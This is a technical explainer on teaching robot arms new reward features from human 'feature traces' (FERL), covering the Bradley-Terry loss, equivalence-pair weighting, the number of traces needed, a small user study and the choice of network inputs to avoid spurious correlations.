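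Some preferences, such as comfort, are too abstract to trace. Someone may know that a robot makes her uneasy without knowing which position would make her most uneasy, and she needs that position to start a trace. Comfort may also depend on distance, posture and noise. If moving the arm away improves one and worsens another, she can't be sure that the feature's value keeps falling throughout the trace.

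A single feature trace doesn't show where a hard limit lies. Suppose the gripper must never enter a certain zone, and every position outside it is equally acceptable. The feature is then 1 inside the zone and 0 outside. A trace across the border has the right order, but it doesn't mark where the value drops. Since the robot's training favours values that keep falling along a trace, it will tend to learn a gradual slope. The person could record many short traces around the border and give relative values for their ends, but that takes much more work. Other methods are designed for limits. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) mentions work in which people teach a robot safety constraints directly, such as a maximum tilt for a cup.

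Traces in FERL's experiments can't teach features that depend on speed. The network's input includes the positions of the joints and objects but not how fast anything is moving, so the network has to return the same value whether the gripper passes a point slowly or quickly. Adding speed to the state would fix this, but the traces would still be awkward to record. To teach a robot to slow down near objects, the person would have to start with the arm already moving fast beside an object, then slow it down while keeping it close. Bobu and colleagues say that informative traces may be difficult to give for this feature.

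Other features have several peaks of different heights. Suppose the person minds coffee over her phone half as much as coffee over her laptop. A trace that starts above the laptop can't pass over the phone, because the feature would have to rise again on the way there. She needs separate traces that start above the phone, with a relative value of 50 per cent. This works for two objects, but on a crowded desk she would have to rate every object and keep her ratings consistent.

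Finally, a preference may depend on something that moving the arm doesn't change. For example, the laptop may need protection from an open cup but not from a closed one. For this case, Ngui and colleagues (2026) added "no preference" traces, along which the feature should keep the same value. The person records ordinary traces with the open cup and "no preference" traces with the closed one. The network also needs an input that distinguishes the two cups. FERL's network has no such input, so it learned the same feature for both. For preferences about how objects are positioned relative to each other, Ngui and colleagues use environment traces.

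Forsey-Smerek and colleagues handle such conditions without traces. They show the person two states and ask in which one the robot respects a given feature better, allowing "equally" as an answer. If the stove is off in both states, for example, the answer for distance to the stove is "equally" wherever the robot is. In one of their experiments, with simulated answers, the robot learned from 100 such questions how a single feature depends on context. One trace supplies several hundred comparisons, but the stove is equally hot in all of them. Because the questions refine a feature the robot already has, a person could first trace closeness to the stove while it is hot, then answer questions about when that closeness matters.

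## Fitting a feature function to the traces

The robot now has about ten traces, each a list of states without feature values. It needs a function that falls along every trace and gives sensible values to states that nobody recorded. FERL breaks the traces into pairs of states and uses a probability model to score how well a neural network orders each pair. It adds the scores into a loss, which is lower when the network fits better, then trains the network to reduce the loss and rescales the result.

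### From traces to pairs

An *ordered pair* is two states from the same trace, where the earlier state should have the higher feature value. The robot uses all such pairs, not just pairs of neighbouring states. A trace of m states contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a trace of 31 states gives 465 and ten such traces give 4,650.

An *equivalence pair* consists of the start states of two traces, or their end states, and the feature should have the same value at both. N traces give N(N − 1) equivalence pairs, half between starts and half between ends, so ten traces give 90.

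The 4,650 comparisons carry less information than 4,650 separate judgements would, because they all come from ten hand movements. If the person misjudges the centre of the laptop and starts one trace in the wrong place, the mistake affects 30 ordered pairs and 9 equivalence pairs. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that statistical analyses of comparison data often assume independent outcomes, an assumption that fails for pairs cut from the same trace.

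### Scoring one pair

For any two states s and s′, FERL turns the network's values into a probability that s has the higher one:

P(s ≻ s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. People have used it to rank tennis players from their match results, and more recently to train language models on human preferences. Here the players are states, and each state beats every later state in its trace.

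Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^φ(s) gives a simpler form:

P(s ≻ s′) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), with d = φ(s) − φ(s′)

The probability depends only on the difference d. Two states with values of 0.9 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.60, and so do two states with values of 5.9 and 5.5.

People don't move the arm perfectly and sometimes record states in the wrong order, so a strict rule that every earlier state must have a higher feature value than later ones could be impossible to satisfy. A probability model allows wrongly ordered pairs but treats them as unlikely.

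Some newer reward models avoid Bradley-Terry. *Robometer* (2026) describes a model that looks at two robot videos together and predicts which is better, instead of scoring each separately and comparing the scores. On unfamiliar data, this raised the agreement between its ranking of trajectories and the correct one from 0.325 to 0.655, where 1 is perfect. Part of the paper's explanation is that separate scores make learning more sensitive to how the scores are calibrated across batches of data. A robot with a missing feature needs more than this joint comparison, because its planner has to add up the values of individual states.

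### The ordered loss

The network should make the recorded orders as probable as possible. That means maximising the product of P(s ≻ s′) over all ordered pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) = Σ log(1 + e^−d)

The loss for a pair of states with equal values is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. It drops to 0.13 if the earlier state's value is higher by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it is lower by 2.

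Without this loss, the network could return the same number for every state, which would satisfy all the equivalence pairs perfectly but give the planner no information about the laptop.

### The equivalence loss

Two starts should have the same value, so the model should be unable to tell which is higher, and P should be 0.5. FERL gets this by penalising both possible orders:

L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)] = Σ log(e^d + 2 + e^−d)

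This loss term is lowest at d = 0 and grows symmetrically on either side. Its minimum is log 4, or about 1.39, so it never reaches zero. Reaching the minimum means only that the model assigns even odds. The 2021 version multiplies the term by one half, which halves the minimum value but leaves it at d = 0.

Bobu and colleagues also tried penalising the distance between the two values directly, and report that this gave worse results.

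Without the equivalence loss, each comparison stays within a single trace, and Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons can produce an overall ranking only if they connect all the items. For example, adding 3 to every value in one trace would leave the ordered loss unchanged. A network can't shift one trace's values this freely, because it computes all values with the same parameters and gives similar states similar values. But this links traces only weakly when they run through different parts of the state space, whereas the equivalence pairs link them directly.

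### Why the equivalence pairs count fifty times

The complete loss is

L = L_ord + λ L_equiv

where λ sets how much the equivalence pairs count. With 4,650 ordered pairs and only 90 equivalence pairs, the ordered loss would dominate at λ = 1. Bobu and colleagues found that training could then settle on a function whose starts, or ends, had clearly different values in different traces. They put each equivalence pair into the dataset five times and set λ to 10.

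Together, these two measures make each equivalence pair count fifty times. In the example with ten traces, the 90 equivalence pairs count as 4,500, almost the same as the number of ordered pairs.

λ alone could have produced the same total weight, but the copies also help because the network trains on small random batches of 32 pairs. If each equivalence pair appeared only once, more than half of the batches would contain none at all, and the others would give λ a sudden large effect. With five copies, only about one batch in twenty has none.

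The balance depends on the number of traces, N, because the number of ordered pairs grows in proportion to N and the number of equivalence pairs grows roughly with N². By the same arithmetic, two traces give 930 ordered pairs and an equivalence weight of 100, while twenty traces give 9,300 ordered pairs and an equivalence weight of 19,000. A single trace gives no equivalence pairs. Someone with very few or very many traces may therefore need a different λ.

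### A small example

Suppose the network currently gives two three-state traces the values (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.3). The values already fall along both traces, but the two traces have different maximums and minimums.

The differences in the six ordered pairs are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 in the first trace and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 in the second. The ordered loss, which is the sum of the pairs' losses, is 3.19. It would be 4.16 if all the values were equal, so the network has learned something from the traces.

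The two starts differ by 0.3 and the two ends by 0.2, which gives an equivalence loss of 1.409 + 1.396 = 2.805. The minimum for two pairs is 2.773, so these differences add only 0.03 to the loss, which is another reason for a large λ.

The table gives the negative derivative of the loss with respect to each state's value, so a positive number means that training raises the value. Each ordered pair adds 1 − P(s ≻ s′), the probability that the model gives to the wrong order, to the number for its earlier state and subtracts the same amount from the number for its later state. Each equivalence pair subtracts from the number for the state with the higher value and adds the same amount to the number for the other state. This amount shrinks to zero as the two values meet.

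| State | Value | Push from ordered pairs | Push from equivalence pairs | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1, start | 0.9 | +0.71 | −0.15 | +0.56 | −0.78 |
| Trace 1, middle | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trace 1, end | 0.1 | −0.71 | +0.10 | −0.61 | +0.29 |
| Trace 2, start | 0.6 | +0.88 | +0.15 | +1.02 | +2.36 |
| Trace 2, middle | 0.4 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
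| Trace 2, end | 0.3 | −0.90 | −0.10 | −1.00 | −1.90 |

At λ = 1, both starts rise and both ends fall. The second trace's pushes are larger, so it slowly catches up. At λ = 10, the starts immediately move towards each other, as do the ends. Once the starts match and the ends match, the equivalence pushes vanish and the ordered pairs move the starts away from the ends.

Training can't change these six numbers independently, because it adjusts the network's parameters. Raising the value at a state above the laptop in one trace also raises it at similar states in the other traces. It also raises the value at similar states that no trace visited, which is how the robot gets values for the rest of the table.

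### The network, the training and the final scale

The network has two layers of 64 units. With 27 input coordinates, it has about 6,000 adjustable parameters, less than a third of the number in the ME-IRL baseline. The units use a *leaky ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The output passes through a *softplus*, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that turns any number into a positive one.

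Bobu and colleagues trained the network for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 32 pairs. They used Adam, a common version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.001. They also used a weight decay of 0.001, which pulls the parameters towards zero and so discourages extreme functions. Ten traces of 31 states give 5,100 pairs including the copies, so the network is updated about 16,000 times. They tried a few settings but did not tune them extensively.

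The last step is to normalise the feature. The robot keeps track of the lowest and highest outputs on the training data and rescales the network's output accordingly:

φ_norm(s) = (φ(s) − φ_min) / (φ_max − φ_min)

If the raw outputs run from 2 to 7, for example, a state with an output of 4.5 gets the value 0.5. The shift loses no information because the comparisons don't determine a zero point. The division puts the features on a common scale, so their weights show their relative importance. Without it, a feature that runs from 0 to 10 would have ten times as much influence on the reward as one that runs from 0 to 1 at the same weight.

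The minimum and maximum come from the training data, not from everything the arm can reach, so the feature can still go below 0 or above 1 outside the traces. A single extreme output in the training data would also squeeze all the other values into a narrow range.

### When a trace briefly goes the wrong way

Suppose the person moves the gripper away from the laptop by a centimetre per recorded state. After the fifteenth state her hand slips, the gripper drifts back by 3 centimetres over the next three states, and then she continues outward until she has recorded 31 states. Of the 465 ordered pairs, 444 are correct, 13 are in the wrong order, and 8 compare two states at the same distance from the laptop.

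Because the gripper passed the same places again, the trace also contains evidence against the mistake. The positions at 12 and 13 centimetres occur three times each, and the nearer position comes first in five of the nine comparisons between them. If the network receives the same state each time the gripper is at a given position, these comparisons alone favour the correct order. Comparisons with the rest of the trace add to this evidence, as do other traces through the same area.

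The loss for a wrongly ordered pair also grows slowly. If the correct difference is 0.1, the loss at that difference is 0.74 for a pair recorded in the wrong order, compared with 0.64 for one recorded correctly. Changing the function to fit the mistake would reduce the loss very little.

Training will still tend to reproduce a wrong order if the gripper never passes the same place twice and no other trace comes near, because the network then has only the wrong order to learn from. Repeating the same mistake in every trace has a similar effect. Mistakes at the starts and ends of traces do more harm than mistakes along the way because equivalence pairs carry extra weight. If one trace of ten starts 10 centimetres from the centre of the laptop, nine heavily weighted pairs push the value at its start towards the value at the centre.

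The definition of a trace allows stretches where the feature should stay level, but training pushes apart the two values in every ordered pair, even when they should be equal. If a person continues a trace for another 10 centimetres after the laptop no longer matters, the robot learns a slope where there should be none. Fang and colleagues list extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow for ties, but FERL allows for ties only between the starts of traces and between their ends. The "no preference" traces of Ngui and colleagues partly address this problem.

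### Why the loss can't reach zero on a fixed scale

The 2021 version of FERL defines a feature as a function with values between 0 and 1. Two values can therefore differ by at most 1, so P can't exceed e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. The loss on every ordered pair is then at least 0.31, however well the network has learned.

Most pairs can't get near that limit. If a feature falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 31 states, neighbouring states differ by only 1/30, and the model gives their correct order a probability of 0.508. The average loss over the trace is about 0.54, not far below the 0.69 of a network that returns a constant. A high loss at the end of training therefore doesn't indicate failure on this scale.

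In the 2022 version, the feature can take any value from zero upwards, so the differences can keep growing and the ordered loss can get as close to zero as the network allows. The equivalence loss still has a minimum of 1.39 per pair. But Bobu and colleagues rescaled the output after every epoch, and if the loss compares the rescaled values, the limit of 0.73 applies again. The networks of Ngui and colleagues also end with a softplus and a rescaling to between 0 and 1.

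The scale also affects which shape has the lowest loss. For a trace of four states on a scale from 0 to 1, the evenly falling values (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) have an ordered loss of 2.76, but the step (1, 1, 0, 0) has a loss of only 2.64. The step has a higher loss on the two pairs with equal values, but its total loss on the other four pairs is lower by a larger amount. If the values can run from 0 to 10, an even fall has a loss of 0.11 and a step has a loss of 1.39. These numbers are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment, and they ignore the network, which can't easily produce a sharp step between neighbouring states. But on a fixed scale, the ordered loss by itself can favour a function that stays high for too long and then drops too fast.

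### Order without spacing

The robot can learn from the traces that the value falls from the laptop's centre to the edge of the area the person cares about, but not how much of the fall happens in the first 10 centimetres. Values of (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0) have the same order, and the person would have recorded the same trace for both.

In its usual setting, the Bradley-Terry model can recover such differences from how often the weaker player wins. If one tennis player beats another 73 per cent of the time, the model puts them 1 apart, and if she wins 60 per cent of the time, 0.4 apart. In a clean trace the earlier state always comes first, so there are no frequencies to learn from. Taken alone, each pair would fit best with an infinitely large difference. The scale, the weight decay and the end of training keep the values finite, and none of these is related to what the person prefers.

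*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in human feedback for language models. Someone may choose apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, but these choices don't show which preference is stronger. Without further information, the strength the model learns depends on how it generalises from one comparison to another.

This does no harm for some purposes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used to pick the best of several answers only has to rank them correctly. Any change to the scale that keeps the order leads to the same choice.

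A robot's reward, however, adds up the feature over many states, so the spacing between the feature's values matters as well as their order. Suppose one path crosses the centre of the laptop in a single state, where the feature is 1, and another passes through the middle zone in three states. If the feature is 0.2 in the middle zone, the second path has a total of 0.6 and is better. If the network has instead learned 0.5 there, which leaves the ranking of the states unchanged, the second path has a total of 1.5 and the planner sends the coffee over the centre of the laptop.

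*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method with the same two stages as FERL. It learns a separate reward for each of several values from Bradley-Terry comparisons, then combines the rewards in a weighted sum. The paper proves that the learned rewards can replace the true ones in such sums, provided that training converges and some further assumptions hold. In practice, according to the paper, nobody knows how to choose comparisons that make the result apply, and far more are needed than the theory's minimum.

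With feature traces, three things determine how the learned values are spaced between the two ends of a trace. The first is how densely the robot recorded the states. At the start of training, all the outputs are nearly equal, and each ordered pair pushes its two values apart with a strength of 0.5. In a trace of 31 states, the first state gets a total push of +15, the second +14, the sixteenth 0 and the last −15, so the values start to form a straight line that falls from the first recorded state to the last. If the gripper moves at a steady speed from the laptop's centre to 30 centimetres away, the sixteenth state is at 15 centimetres, where the intended feature is also at half its maximum. But if the person hesitates at first and the sixteenth state is only 5 centimetres out, training starts by placing the halfway value there, although the intended feature is still at 83 per cent of its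 maximum.

Slow traces also contribute more pairs. A trace with 61 states gives 1,830 ordered pairs, almost four times as many as one with 31. Keeping only states that are equally spaced along the path would remove both effects, though this is again inferred from the formulas and not tested.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result for human preferences. If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't match how people choose, the fitted reward depends on which pairs they compared and how often. In the paper's example, this reverses the order of two items. Feature traces don't match the model either, because it treats the order within a trace as probabilistic, when the order within a clean trace is certain.

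The second influence is regularisation. Weight decay favours functions that change gradually, so it tends to smooth out a sharp edge, such as the one at a hard limit. It distorts a steady slope, like that of the laptop feature, less.

The network itself also affects what feature is learned. Ngui and colleagues trained several networks on the same environment traces, made by moving the laptop. One network received precomputed relations between the gripper and each object, such as the distance to the object's outline, and learned a feature close to the intended one. Two others had to work out such relations from the raw geometry and learned a much wider area of high values around the laptop. These results come from five training runs per setting, on traces that the researchers made themselves.

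More information from the person could also fix the spacing. FERL's relative values fix it for the ends of a trace, so a person can fix it for the middle by starting some traces there. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest ranking the comparisons by strength of preference, for example by assuming that people answer faster when their preference is strong. Under reasonable assumptions, such a ranking determines all the values up to a shift and a change of scale. In tests with simulated choices and response times, their method needed 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. For the laptop, the person could be asked whether the first 10 centimetres away from it matter more than the next 10.

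Tests of a learned feature should therefore measure order and spacing separately. Rank correlation compares only the order of the states with the intended order, while mean squared error compares the values. Ngui and colleagues report both. When they trained FERL's network on environment traces, it could not learn the correct values because its input contained too little information about the scene. The rank correlation indicated that the network had still found small areas of higher values directly over the laptop. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring spacing alone by correlating the sizes of the learned and true differences across many pairs of items, ignoring which item in each pair is higher.

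## How many traces are needed and who can give them

FERL takes the number of traces, N, as an input, so someone has to choose it before the person starts moving the arm. If N is too small, the laptop feature will be wrong in places no trace came near, and if N is too large, the person will waste time giving extra traces when they only wanted to correct one motion.

### The error of an expert's features

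Bobu and colleagues measured how the error changes with the number of traces, N, for the six features described earlier, on a JACO arm with seven joints. An expert, someone who knew how the algorithm works, had recorded 20 or 40 traces per feature. For each feature and each N, the researchers drew ten random subsets of N traces and trained a network on each. Their statistics imply nine values of N, and therefore 540 networks.

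They tested every network on 10,000 states drawn at random from everything the arm can reach, many of them far from any trace. The error is the average squared difference between the learned feature and the ground truth, the formula that the expert was trying to teach:

MSE = (1/10,000) Σ (φ_learned(s) − φ_true(s))²

To put this number in context, they divided it by the average error of untrained networks with random parameters:

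MSE_norm = MSE / MSE_random

A perfect feature has a normalised error of 0, and one no better than an untrained network has a normalised error of 1.

The features for height above the table and closeness to the laptop did well with four traces, but others, such as the region between two objects, needed more. With ten traces, maps of the learned values closely matched the intended formulas for most features, but for the region between two objects the network had learned only the general shape.

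Three analyses of variance, which compare the differences between groups with the variation within them, support the general pattern. At the largest N, the trained networks had far lower errors than untrained ones (F(1, 113) = 372, p < 0.0001). The error also depended on N (F(8, 526) = 21.1, p < 0.0001), and for most features it fell as N grew. The standard error across the ten subsets depended on N too (F(8, 45) = 3.10, p = 0.0072) and shrank with more traces, so the error depended less on which traces the robot received.

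The experiment's design explains part of this last effect. Two random sets of ten traces from a pool of 20 have five traces in common on average, while two sets of four have fewer than one. The larger sets would therefore produce more similar features in any case, and fresh recordings by different people would probably vary more.

An untrained network is also easy to beat when a feature is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the circle around the laptop contains a tenth of the test states, the feature runs from 0 to 1, and an untrained network returns about 0.5 everywhere. The untrained network then has an error of about 0.23, while a function that returns 0 everywhere, and so ignores the laptop, has an error of 0.017. That function's normalised error is 0.07, which looks excellent, but a robot using it would carry coffee over the laptop. The normalised error alone can't rule out this failure,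 but the maps do so for the laptop feature that Bobu and colleagues trained on ten traces, since its values peak above the laptop.

Ngui and colleagues report a measure that would expose such a function. They count states with a feature value of 0.4 or more as high-cost and compute the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged states that are high-cost, and recall is the share of high-cost states that the network flags. A perfect feature has an area of 1. A function that returns the same value everywhere has an area equal to the share of high-cost states in the test set, which is under 4 per cent in the example above. In their 2026 experiments, FERL's network and three newer ones all learned to avoid the laptop as the number of robot traces grew, though one of the newer networks needed more traces than the others. This supports the earlier laptop result, which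 also came from traces made by researchers.

### Why some features need more traces

The number of traces needed depends most on the feature's shape. Height above the table varies linearly with one coordinate, so a few traces determine it almost everywhere. The feature for the region between two objects has two peaks with a lower ridge between them, and a trace over one part gives little information about the others. The laptop feature is the same on every side of the laptop, but the feature for closeness to a person falls at different rates in different directions. A trace to the person's side therefore doesn't show how far away the robot should stay in front.

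If a person leads the gripper away from the laptop in four directions at right angles, some points on the edge, 30 centimetres from the laptop, are 21 centimetres from the nearest trace. With eight evenly spaced directions, no point on the edge is more than about 11 centimetres from a trace. Four traces can be enough because the network fills the gaps smoothly, and the intended feature is smooth there too. But if the person doesn't mind the cup passing over a small spot beside the laptop, where she keeps a coaster, all four traces could miss that spot.

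The count also holds only if the traces vary, since copies add no information. In the experiment, the four traces were random draws from a pool that the expert had deliberately spread over several directions and heights. Four traces all recorded to the right of the laptop provide less information.

More traces are also needed if the object will move between teaching and use, because the person has to record traces with the object, here a laptop, in several places. Four directions at each of five places would make 20 traces. Bobu and colleagues doubled the size of the pool of traces for this feature, but they don't state how many of them the robot needed to learn it.

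Sometimes no number of robot traces is enough. Ngui and colleagues placed a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid next to the laptop. Every trace that led away from the laptop also led away from the cup, and none of the four networks learned from robot traces that only the laptop mattered. They all learned high values around the place where both objects had started. With environment traces that moved the laptop away, one of the newer networks learned a feature close to the ground truth, but FERL's network still failed. If errors stay high after many traces, it is worth checking whether two objects have stayed in the same arrangement throughout.

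### When to stop recording

The following procedure is a recommendation that the FERL experiments did not test. It combines FERL's training method with ordinary checks on held-out data.

1. Record six traces that differ as much as possible in direction, height and the posture of the arm. If the object will move in use, move it between traces.
2. Set one trace aside, fit the feature to the other five, and count how many of the ordered pairs in the sixth trace the network gets right. Repeat this for each of the six.
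3. Compare the value at the start of each held-out trace with the values at the other starts, and do the same for the ends.
4. Wherever a trace fails, record two more nearby.
5. Test every new trace before training on it. Stop when several in a row pass, from places unlike the earlier ones.

Six traces is a reasonable starting point because four were enough for the simpler features and an ordinary user will be less precise than the expert was. The held-out data should be whole traces rather than individual pairs, because pairs from one trace share the same few states and a random selection of pairs would mostly repeat what the network saw in training.

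The share of correct pairs is easier to interpret than the loss, which can stay high even for a well-fitted feature. The target should be slightly below 100 per cent. In the earlier example of a hand that slipped for a moment, even the correct feature would match only 444 of the 465 recorded pairs, or 95 per cent.

The person should look at each trace's score as well as the average. Suppose the network has learned how far left the gripper is instead of how close it is to the laptop. It will order every pair correctly in a trace that moves right and every pair incorrectly in a trace that moves left. A perfect score on a single held-out trace is therefore weak evidence, because a completely wrong feature can happen to decrease along it.

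Step 3 is there because a trace can have the right order but the wrong values, as in the earlier example of a trace recorded high above the laptop.

For example, suppose five of the six traces score between 94 and 98 per cent, and the one that leads away behind the laptop scores 58. The person records two more traces behind the laptop, at different heights. If the network gets these right without having trained on them, the first trace was probably clumsy, and she can delete it. If the network fails on them too, it had too little data about that area, and all three traces should go into the next round of training. If more traces there don't raise the score, the cause is probably something other than the number of traces, such as the network's inputs.

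A few new traces can only reveal large gaps. If the feature is still wrong in one direction out of five, two new traces in random directions will both pass 64 per cent of the time, and five will all pass 33 per cent of the time. The person should therefore aim new traces at places she hasn't covered instead of picking them at random.

Held-out traces can't reveal a mistake that all the traces share. If the cup always stood next to the laptop, or the person misjudged the laptop's centre every time, the network will pass every test. One possible safeguard, which Bobu and colleagues suggest as future work, is to show the person the learned feature or some of the motions it leads to and let her decide whether to accept it.

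### Letting the robot choose the next trace

In this procedure, the person must work out where the robot needs more data. Bobu and colleagues propose shifting this work to the robot by letting it choose the starting positions, but they did not test the idea. The robot would train an ensemble of several networks, each starting from different random parameters, and ask for traces where their outputs differ.

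The proposal doesn't fit FERL's default assumptions very well. A trace normally starts at the feature's maximum, but the networks may disagree most at a spot 20 centimetres behind the laptop, where the feature is only partly present. A person who starts there has to supply a relative value. She could also start above the laptop as usual and lead the gripper through that spot, so it may be better for the robot to ask for a trace that passes through the spot than for one that starts there.

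Related methods that learn whole rewards have used ensembles successfully. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a robot that trains three reward models and asks the person to compare two trajectories. The robot picks a pair for which each model predicts a clear winner but the models differ on which trajectory wins. In the experiments, the robot learned faster with these questions.

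With very little data, though, the ensemble's disagreement may be unreliable. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compares questions chosen by disagreement with random questions on a simulated running robot, after 25, 50 or 100 initial comparisons. Choosing by disagreement was better in all three cases, but its advantage was smaller at 25 and 100 than at 50. The paper's likely explanation is that 25 comparisons are too few to train a useful ensemble and that 100 are enough to learn a good reward even with random questions. An ensemble trained on only four feature traces could easily disagree in the wrong places, so the person should still choose the first few traces.

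In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) object more generally to asking people to try again, because this puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to convey a feature. Their robot examines demonstrations to find which of its features the person paid too little attention to. It then shows her two motions that differ in those features, tells her which features to focus on, and asks which motion she prefers. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when there were few questions. In a user study, both the targeted questions and the explanations significantly improved the reward the robot recovered.

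This method sets the weights of features that the robot already has, so it can't replace traces for a missing feature. But the objection applies to step 4 of the procedure above. A person who gave poor traces behind the laptop may have trouble reaching that side, and two more attempts could be just as poor. It might help if the robot explained its request, as in the method of Merker and colleagues, by telling her that it is unsure about the area behind the laptop. She would then at least know what the new traces are for.

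### Can other people teach a feature?

The expert in the first experiment knew how the algorithm would use each trace. To find out whether other people can teach features, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 participants from their campus. All were aged 18 to 30 and had a technical background, and 11 were men. They dragged a simulated JACO arm with a mouse.

Before the session, the researchers gave participants a video and a manual with pictures of traces that lead to good and bad features. The session began with ten minutes of practice, in which participants taught the robot a feature for closeness to a person, with the same 30-centimetre limit in every direction. The researchers first showed them the correct feature on 10,000 states, then answered questions and explained how to vary the traces. After ten practice traces, each participant saw the feature the robot had learned and heard what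 had gone right and wrong. Nobody took the option to repeat the practice.

In the main part of the study, each participant recorded ten traces, without feedback, to teach each of three features: height above the table, closeness to the laptop, and the version of closeness to a person that extends further in front. Since everyone gave the same number, the study shows what ten traces achieve but not how many a beginner needs.

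The researchers compared the participants' features with 12 untrained networks per feature and with 12 features trained on expert traces. They recorded the expert traces themselves in the same simulator, 20 per feature, and drew sets of ten from them. The kind of input had a large effect on the error (F(2, 103) = 132.8, p < 0.0001). Untrained networks had significantly higher errors than both the participants' features and the experts' (p < 0.0001 for each). The difference between participants and experts was not significant (p = 0.0964).

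This last result doesn't show that the participants taught as well as the experts. If the two groups were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear in about one study in ten. That is too often to establish a difference, but it is hardly evidence of equality. With groups this small, comparing 12 participants with 12 expert sets on one feature would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about four times out of five. Each participant taught three features, which gives 36 results per group, but the participants' results still come from only 12 people. To support equality, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how large a difference they could ignore, then show that the data excluded anything larger. They don't claim equality, and write that they expect non-experts to do somewhat worse.

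The expert group used as a benchmark may not represent what experts typically achieve with a mouse, because the researchers chose sets whose features had errors similar to those from the real arm. The group's 12 sets also overlap, since they all come from the same 20 traces.

The participants answered eight questions on a seven-point scale after teaching, and eleven after seeing the learned features. Their answers suggest that they found it easy to think of traces, felt they understood how the traces affected the feature, and believed they had taught successfully. The evidence that teaching took little effort, time or stress was weaker. Seeing the results tended to strengthen their belief that they had taught well, and they judged that the robot had learned the correct feature. Bobu and colleagues caution that study participants may be inclined to answer positively.

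Most of the frustration was with the mouse. One participant wrote, "With manual control of the arm it would have been a lot easier." That is plausible, but the study had no group that moved a real arm.

Participants who did better than average on all three features were more certain, even before seeing the results, that the robot had learned the right feature (p = 0.001). They were also more inclined to think that they had succeeded (p = 0.0203) and found teaching easier (p = 0.0202). If this holds up, a robot could ask the person how well she thinks the traces went and request more if she has doubts. But the comparison splits only 12 people into two groups and repeats the test for each question. Only the first of the three results would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of questions.

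The participants also had an advantage over the person with the coffee, because the researchers told them which feature to teach and described it in advance. Their task was to turn a known function into traces. Someone who has just pushed a robot arm away from her laptop first has to realise that its closeness to the laptop bothered her, and then decide at what distance it stops mattering. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, and that people without a technical background might do worse. Ngui and colleagues plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene, but have not yet run it.

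## Choosing what the feature network sees

A feature that orders every held-out trace correctly can still be wrong, because the arm's posture and its distance from the edge of the table also change as the person leads it away from the laptop. If the network receives all of these as input, it can use any of them to learn a function that decreases along each trace. A function based on posture or distance from the table edge would rely on a *spurious correlation*, a relation that holds in the training data but not in general.

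### Several functions for the same traces

Suppose the wrist joint is always 10 centimetres to the left of the gripper while the person records. The network could then learn how close the wrist is to a point 10 centimetres left of the laptop's centre. Along the traces, this function has the same values as the laptop feature. Later the arm reaches in from the other side, with the wrist 10 centimetres to the right of the gripper. When the cup is over the laptop's centre, the wrist is now 20 centimetres from that point, so the learned feature is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and it peaks when the cup is 20 centimetres to the left of the centre.

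A few traces with the wrist on the right would rule this function out. But the network could substitute any other joint for the gripper in a similar way, and ten short traces can't vary all the joints independently.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage such substitutes do. They trained whole rewards rather than single features, but used the same Bradley-Terry model that FERL applies to pairs of states. In one task, where a simulated arm had to reach a target, the reward learned from 52,326 comparisons predicted 96.6 per cent of new comparisons correctly. Yet a robot trained to maximise that reward folded its arm and spun, and reached the target only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward.

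The true reward in this task depended on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, the robot performed much better. Its performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs they left in. They also found that accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted the robot's performance, so testing on held-out traces can't replace a sensible choice of inputs.

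### From 97 numbers to 9

The shortest complete description of the scene in FERL's experiments has 13 numbers: the arm's seven joint angles and three coordinates for each of two objects. Forward kinematics calculates the gripper's position from the joint angles. A network could learn this calculation from enough data, but Bobu and colleagues found that the network learned much better features, and needed fewer traces, when they did the calculation beforehand and gave it the results.

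The results include the position of every joint and its rotation matrix, nine numbers that describe which way the joint is turned. Together with the original 13 numbers, they make a list of 97, with much of the information repeated several times. The researchers then tried shorter lists.

| Inputs | What they contain | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 7 joint angles, 21 joint coordinates, 6 object coordinates, 63 rotation entries | The network frequently relied on spurious correlations |
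| 36 | The 27 joint and object coordinates, and the gripper's 9 rotation entries | Closeness to a person and to a laptop in a new position came out significantly worse |
| 27 or 9 | Either the coordinates or the rotation entries | Lower errors than with 36 inputs, for all six features and every number of traces |
| 9 | The coordinates of the gripper and the two objects | The network learned the fine shape of the region between two objects |

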